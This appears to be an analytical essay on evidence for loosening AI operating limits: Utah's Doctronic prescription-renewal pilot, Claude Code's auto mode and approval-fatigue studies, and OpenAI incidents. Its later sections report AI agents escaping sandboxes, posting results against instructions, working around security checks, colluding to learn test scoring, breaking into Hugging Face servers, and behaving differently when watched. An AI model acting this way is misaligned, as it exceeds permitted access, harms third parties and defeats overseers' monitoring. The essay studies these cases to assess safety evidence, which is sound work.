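If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the 3/T rule would put the true rate below about 1.2%. A count by class would support that claim for each class separately, while the pilot's actual rule supports it only for the whole mix of drugs. Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, can cause serious bleeding. If requests were spread evenly over the list, only about four of the 250 patients would be renewing one of these three drugs. Finding no dangerous renewals among four patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 53%.

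Phase 3 has a similar weakness. Suppose the system makes 2,000 renewals in a month and four of them are dangerous. A 5% sample would have only a 19% chance of including at least one of the four, and a 10% sample would have a 34% chance.

The agreement also sets no numerical threshold for advancing to the next phase, though it requires Doctronic to report approval rates and agreement with physicians. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says only that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase 2, and the state has not said what rate of disagreement with physicians would be too high.

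### The company's 99.2%

Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The study's authors include the company's two founders. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 496 cases (99.2%), with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 98.0% to 99.8%.

The agreement figure's relevance to renewals is a bigger problem than chance. Urgent-care patients usually have a new complaint, while a renewal requires someone to decide whether a drug still suits a patient who has taken it for months or years. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce had described the figure as agreement on "prescription recommendations", and that critics noted the lack of peer review.

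The study's standard for a match also seems lenient. The system and the clinician gave the same main diagnosis only 81% of the time, so they disagreed in about 95 cases. Yet the study can have counted their treatment plans as different in at most four of those. Many illnesses call for similar treatment, but a measure that misses so much disagreement about diagnosis is a poor predictor of how the system will handle renewals.

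### What physicians thought of the renewals

In May, Utah released figures for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, a physician who reviewed a recommended renewal "agreed" if the information the system had gathered was enough to justify it. Physicians agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, which is different from finding that the drug was wrong.

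The disagreement rate was therefore 9%, compared with 0.8% in the earlier study. The earlier study's 99.2% agreement rate was of little use for predicting this pilot's results. This does not necessarily mean the system got worse, because the two studies measured different things.

Utah's data sheet gives no sample size. Bubbles' critical blog post *If it looks like a press release* describes the sheet as "full of percentages without a denominator". Without the counts, nobody outside the pilot can calculate proper intervals. The interval for the 91% would be about 86% to 95% if the figures came from 250 requests, and about 89% to 93% if they came from 1,000. Even these intervals would be too narrow if many requests came from the same patients, and Doctronic says that people often come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug.

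The higher figure, 97%, is the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians supported the system. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and usually thought the renewal was justified.

This shows how many of the first physicians' doubts a colleague shared, but it is biased upwards as a measure of agreement because only disputed renewals got a second opinion, which could add approvals but never remove them. Suppose two physicians reviewed every case, and each independently questioned 9%. At least one would approve about 99% of the renewals, but both would approve only 83%. The 91% is the fairer headline figure, and a second review of some approved cases would make it easier to interpret.

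### Too loose and too tight at once

Physicians also reviewed the referrals. They agreed with 69% and thought the other 31% were overly cautious. The results for both kinds of decision, scaled to 1,000 requests, are:

| System's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Refer to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 |

The 65 disputed renewals and 87 needless referrals may mean that the limit is too loose for some drugs or symptoms and too tight for others. If so, the state could tighten some referral rules and relax others, but it would need the results for each drug, which it has not published.

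The table also gives a better test of the system than the 91%. Physicians wanted more information in 258 cases (65 + 193), and the system had referred 193 of them, or about 75%. If the 65 disputed renewals are reduced to the 22 still in doubt after the second review, the share rises to about 90%. The first physicians agreed with the system in 848 cases. A program that approved every request would have matched them in 742 while catching none of the doubtful ones, so a system can agree with physicians often and still miss the cases that matter.

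A more basic disagreement is whether a renewal is a clerical task or a medical decision. Doctronic's proposal describes refills as "repetitive administrative tasks". Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, replied that many require judgment about side effects, overdue tests and changes in a patient's condition. Physicians in the pilot wanted more information in about a quarter of cases, which supports Public Citizen's view. That share might be lower among other patients, however, because people who use a chatbot for renewals may be less likely to have a regular doctor or recent tests.

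The two errors also differ greatly in severity. A needless referral takes some of the patient's time and requires Doctronic to provide a free video consultation, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The system would then probably also approve some of the 193 cases that physicians were glad to receive. Before loosening the rules, the state should set an acceptable error rate and test the new version on enough reviewed cases, as in Cho and Sun's procedure for choosing a threshold. For now, the state is in no hurry to loosen them. In its data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), it describes overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

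### The medical board's request for suspension

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

The state refused the next day. It said the program was already operating at the normal standard of care because physicians were approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It also suggested that board members had bypassed the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting. The board addressed this concern on 21 May by unanimously ratifying the letter in public, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), and voted to hold a joint meeting with the AI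 office. The board and the office have since set up a working group.

Refusing to suspend Phase 1 was reasonable because physician approval already protected patients from most of the system's errors. That argument does not apply to Phases 2 and 3, when the drug may reach the patient before any physician has looked at the case. The board's objection is much stronger for those phases, and the state will need evidence from Phase 1 to answer it.

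The safety record offers little such evidence so far. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident about three months into the pilot. Doctronic had rated the possible harm in disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. But the physicians' checks contributed to that record along with the system, and harm from a drug may take longer than three months to appear.

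### Reviewers who work with the company

The physicians who produced the 91% figure work with Doctronic. They may be honest and still lean towards approval, especially if they see the system's recommendation before deciding for themselves. Their ties to Doctronic could also explain some of the "overly cautious" verdicts, because every referral takes up its physicians' time.

In reply, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Axios that the company is following the process as designed, with physicians overseeing every prescription in the first phase. That addresses concerns about patient safety better than concerns about measurement. Independent physicians could decide a random sample of cases without seeing what the system or the first reviewer had recommended. If they agreed with Doctronic's reviewers about as often as with each other, the 91% figure would be much more convincing.

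In *Healthcare AI*, slides prepared for the board, the State of Utah says that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, but it gives no figures. Agreement between reviewers is the right comparison, since physicians often differ and no system could match all of them. If the state calculated that agreement from the second reviews, which covered only disputed cases, the result would understate how often physicians usually agree.

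### Missing health records

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show test results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or the notes from a recent hospital stay. A prescription may still look active after the patient's doctor has decided to stop the drug. At the board's May meeting, chair Alan Smith noted that the system depends on what patients tell it, and that they may leave things out on purpose or by accident.

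In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options. It could require either access to a patient's full record or a free video visit, have Doctronic recommend these and record why patients decline, or change nothing. It chose the second option. A strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor. People in this group make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, and may benefit most from the service.

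The office's main defence is that ordinary renewals often rely on incomplete information too. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on their own records, and busy clinics approve many requests without looking closely at recent tests. The memorandum concedes that this comparison has limits, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and a full medical history matters most in long-term illness.

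Two of the office's other arguments are weaker. It says the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it mentions kidney tests as relevant for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring blood tests for several other listed drugs. The office also relies on physician review in Phase 1, but that safeguard weakens in later phases, and a reviewer who sees only what the chatbot collected can't fill gaps in the record anyway.

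The memorandum tightened the limits for riskier drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, along with similar medicines. Patients on the three drugs for blood clots would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. They would also start with a 30-day supply and see a physician after about 90 days. Doctronic would have to remove a clause from its terms of service that said it could not be liable for malpractice. Clinicians' objections prompted the changes to the drug rules, and the memorandum cites no pilot results to support those changes. Relying on expert judgment was sensible here, because a pilot with 250 patients was unlikely to reveal a rare reaction to flecainide.

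### Agreement and patient outcomes

Agreement with physicians is a practical early measure because it is available within days for every reviewed case. But a physician and an AI system can make the same mistake, particularly when both work from the same incomplete information. Testers could partly address this problem by submitting invented patients with a known danger, such as a new drug that interacts with the one being renewed, and counting how many the system refers. An outside team has probed the system for weaknesses and found some that a hostile user might exploit. The state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

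The pilot's purpose is to improve health, and agreement can't show whether it does. Doctronic's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* argues that critics should compare the company's system with the present one, in which about 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medication. The comparison is fair in principle, since delayed renewals can also hurt people, but the possible benefit is much smaller than that number. Pavelle himself attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, and that includes people who can't afford the drug.

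To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare the system's users with similar patients who renew prescriptions in the ordinary way. They could count emergency visits, serious side effects and days without medication. Utah said at the launch that it was tracking adherence and safety outcomes, but its three-month update deferred most measures of benefit to later phases. The state therefore plans to loosen supervision before it knows how much good the system does. It can justify a small Phase 2 because outcome data require more patients, but expanding to Phase 3 without those data would be much harder to defend.

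### The independent review and the pilot's status

In March, the article in JAMA Health Forum criticised the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation. The state had started such an evaluation by the time it presented its slides to the board, including a check of the data that Doctronic reports. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

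Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase 1 and that the state had begun its independent review, but gave no results. Phase 1 was meant to cover 250 patients. Without the patient count, outsiders can't tell whether few people had used the service or the state was holding it back. Fierce Healthcare also says that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases for review in Phase 2, although the signed agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

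The agreement's 12 months were due to end in late October 2026, with one possible extension of up to a year.

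## AI coding agents and permission limits

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and can run commands on a computer. A developer might ask it to fix a bug, and it will search the files, change the code, run the tests and send the result to colleagues. Utah's renewal system can only approve a request or refer it, but a coding agent can do almost anything its user could do at a keyboard.

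Other people depend on much of what a coding agent can access. Developers in a company usually keep their code in a shared *repository*, a store that records every change, and they use the same databases, networks and clusters of computers. Many agents can also use the internet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's log. In one, a user told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. Another agent tried to alter a live company database without permission.

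A coding agent's operating limit is a *permission limit*, which sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need approval and those that are barred. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, argue that an organisation should assess what an agent can do separately from what it may do, so a very capable agent can still have narrow permissions. They would let an agent act under supervision if people can undo its mistakes. They consider adding code to a repository reversible, but not sending commands to a chemical plant.

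### Auto mode, from preview to default

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of *auto mode*, in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit the current project without a check, because the user can review and reverse those edits. The second model checks most other actions, such as commands and web requests.

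If the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Auto mode bars sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so users who want to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode from 14 August. Large business customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

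The new default, auto mode, loosened the limit for developers who had read every permission request, but many others had already removed most of their own protection. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and that 62% of users had either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. Auto mode is stricter for these users because it ignores personal rules that would allow nearly any command.

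### What 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 bad ones can show

Anthropic tested the check offline on records of its employees' work. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 *overreaching* actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

The first figure is fairly precise. About 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 actions give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, if the actions are independent. The main doubt is whether employees of an AI company use the agent the way staff at a bank or hospital would.

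The second figure is much weaker. Nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 8% to 30%. The sample is also selective, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the check may be worse at catching. Anthropic also used these cases to choose between versions of the check, so they were not the fresh test set that Chatrath and colleagues recommend. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, the check missed only 5.7%. The two tests covered different kinds of action, but the gap is a reason to be careful with artificial cases.

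How much harm users suffer depends on how often the agent overreaches as well as on the check's two error rates. If the agent overreached once in 10,000 actions, then over a million actions the check would miss about 17 overreaching actions and block 83, along with some 4,000 harmless ones. If it overreached once in 100 actions, the check would miss about 1,700 in the same million. Anthropic did not publish how often the agent overreaches or set a tolerated level of harm.

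The share of sessions with a blocked action does not show whether the blocks were correct. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so Gusto's figure could come entirely from false alarms. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out.

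In discussing the 17% figure, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. The case for making it the default therefore depends on how carefully users review actions before approving them.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

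The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's counts imply these combinations:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The difference is too large to be due to chance. A person would also have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them (right-hand column), so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

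Testers also became less attentive during a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. This decline is often called *approval fatigue*.

The study probably exaggerates how careless developers are. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they knew less about the code than its owner would. But people who know they are being evaluated may read more carefully than usual. The 89% figure also has a weakness, because the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If a few commands made up most of the 1,053 trials, the result is weak evidence about other dangers. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so the study compares missed dangers but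 not false alarms.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to the August announcement (the earlier article gave 93%). Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove that people have stopped reading them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, and read plans more critically than single commands.

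### Harm in real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety software had flagged for review, from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and judged how clearly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm rated 7 or higher, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

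These shares are of flagged sessions only. If the safety software flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm per session would be the same in both. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so outsiders can't check this or calculate an interval.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so users who follow this advice will use manual approval more often when a mistake would be serious. That could make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. A fairer test would randomly assign the mode to consenting users and count serious harms per thousand actions.

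All of this evidence comes from Anthropic or firms it hired, and Anthropic sells the product and benefits when it interrupts users less. Two of those firms tried to get harmful actions past Anthropic's safeguards, and the check missed fewer of these actions after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also set an easy target: being at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests. I think the tester study is good evidence that auto mode is safer than inattentive approval, but nobody has published the data needed to judge whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

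### When supervisors stop reading

A supervised pilot can make an agent look safer than it is if the supervisors approve requests by habit. Suppose an agent makes 100 dangerous requests during a pilot. Attentive supervisors would refuse all of them, but supervisors who catch 13.6% would refuse only about 14. A company that measured dangerous behaviour by counting refusals would then report about a seventh of the true number.

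The error can also make the agent seem to improve. If the supervisors' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% as they grew tired, refusals would drop by about 70% even though the agent had not changed. A company might take this drop as a reason to loosen the limit. The physicians who review Utah's renewals could also become less attentive, since they too approve most of what they see.

To correct for this, a company can regularly plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did once, and measure what share the supervisors catch. Dividing the number of real refusals by that share gives an estimate of how many dangerous requests there were. In the example, 14 refusals and a catch rate of 13.6% give an estimate of about 103, close to the true 100. The method works only if the planted requests are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

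### Rules that users write themselves

Letting people set rules beforehand can also reduce the number of requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this independently of the AI companies. The 113 participants had no professional software background, and the tasks involved everyday activities such as email and travel, not coding. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task.

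One group approved every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Own rules |
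|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |

The 35 participants who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, though they felt as much in control as the other groups did. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, but 23 participants chose "ask" for it.

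The rules group differed from the group that approved each action by about 20 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 32. Its difference from the automated review group was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People were assigned to groups at random at first, but later recruits all went into the rules group to make up its numbers. The result was similar among the 94 people from the randomised stage, though only 16 of them were in the rules group.

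The automated group is the most instructive for coding agents. The AI model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A check that finds every problem can still protect people poorly if the person making the final decision tends to approve what they are shown.

Yan's participants stopped far more bad actions than Anthropic's testers did, but they saw at most 18 plain-language descriptions, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching. A developer may read hundreds of technical requests before a dangerous one appears. The simulation also had no real consequences, so its percentages should not be applied to coding agents.

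### OpenAI's paused pilot

In 2026, OpenAI ran what amounts to a supervised pilot among its own staff, with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model behaved in ways the company's tests had not revealed, and that OpenAI paused access to it.

In one case, the model's task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same point, so they had barely tested the sandbox, and it had looked stronger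 than it was.

OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Posting code may be reversible in Zheng and colleagues' sense, but people who have read the code still know what they learned from it. This leak did little damage, though a leak of a customer's data could have been serious.

In another case, the model worked around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private answers. OpenAI concluded that a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. A permission limit applied to each action separately will miss this.

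OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that watches the whole task and can pause the work and alert the user. To check the changes, it replayed "a small set" of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. It then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

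The replays are weak evidence for loosening the limit again. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The test also used failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it could not show how the monitor would handle a new kind. Severity ratings for a safeguard should reflect what could have happened as well as what did. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model could stop on that machine if it had not timed out.

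### The test that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators connected its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, with some of its usual safeguards switched off so the results would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to have no contact with the internet or the other agents. In drone terms, this was a closed site, where the predicted effect on outsiders is practically zero.

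Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, running code on 41 servers and downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

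There had been warnings for weeks. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
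| 4–5 July | Agent activity brought down an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None, because OpenAI had not noticed |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and traced the attack the next day |

When staff made their decision on 27 June, they knew that the agents were communicating and probing the network, which the test design ruled out. A suitable stage gate would have ended the run after any contact between the agents, regardless of the on-call team's judgment.

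METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been learning how the test was scored. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small percentage took part, and a trial with a few dozen might have shown nothing unusual.

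Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that no OpenAI model had ever found a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The test's designers had not meant to include impossible tasks. Earlier testing had therefore failed to predict what very persistent agents do when they cannot succeed and what happens when such agents find each other.

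Three researchers conducted the investigation over six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and they relied heavily on AI to read the records. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, notes in a summary that they did not examine the safeguards or OpenAI's plans to improve them.

OpenAI has since tightened its limits. It is building stronger isolation for tests. It also now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in reinforcement-learning training or an evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June and may be the most useful change.

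OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company also used the incident to improve a monitor, so a test on the same incident may overstate how well the monitoring works. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically, with independent researchers investigating the worst.

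### Why these limits are hard to predict

A drone's separation distance depends on a few quantities, such as speed and height, that engineers can vary in a simulation, but there is no such list for a coding agent's actions. The same command can be routine in a private repository and cause a serious leak in a public one. Companies therefore write limits in terms of consequences, such as "do not delete shared data", and need software to decide which actions have those consequences. Yan built a program that sorted tools by consequence, using their descriptions. When a rule barred one kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

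The agents also change every few months. Anthropic's offline tests used a checking model called Sonnet 4.6, and by August its users had newer agents such as Claude Opus 5. Evidence about an old version therefore only partly applies to a new one, just as a robotaxi's record in one city only partly applies in another. In OpenAI's pilot, the new model's greater persistence improved its work but also made it more likely to exceed its limits.

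Finally, an agent may behave differently when it is being tested or watched. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A safe record in one setting can therefore be a very poor guide to an agent's behavior in another. This comparison changed the agent's instructions and surroundings, so it doesn't show whether being watched affects behavior. But expectations about scrutiny do seem to matter. According to METR, many agents believed that a grader would read their records, and they planned their actions around that belief.

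People also change their behaviour when they are observed, but the effect usually fades during a pilot as drivers and physicians get used to being watched. An agent that starts each session afresh may not get used to it. A company can measure the difference by giving the same agent matching tasks with and without signs of a test, while monitoring both equally closely. If the agent oversteps its permissions more often without the signs, the company should base its limit on that higher rate.
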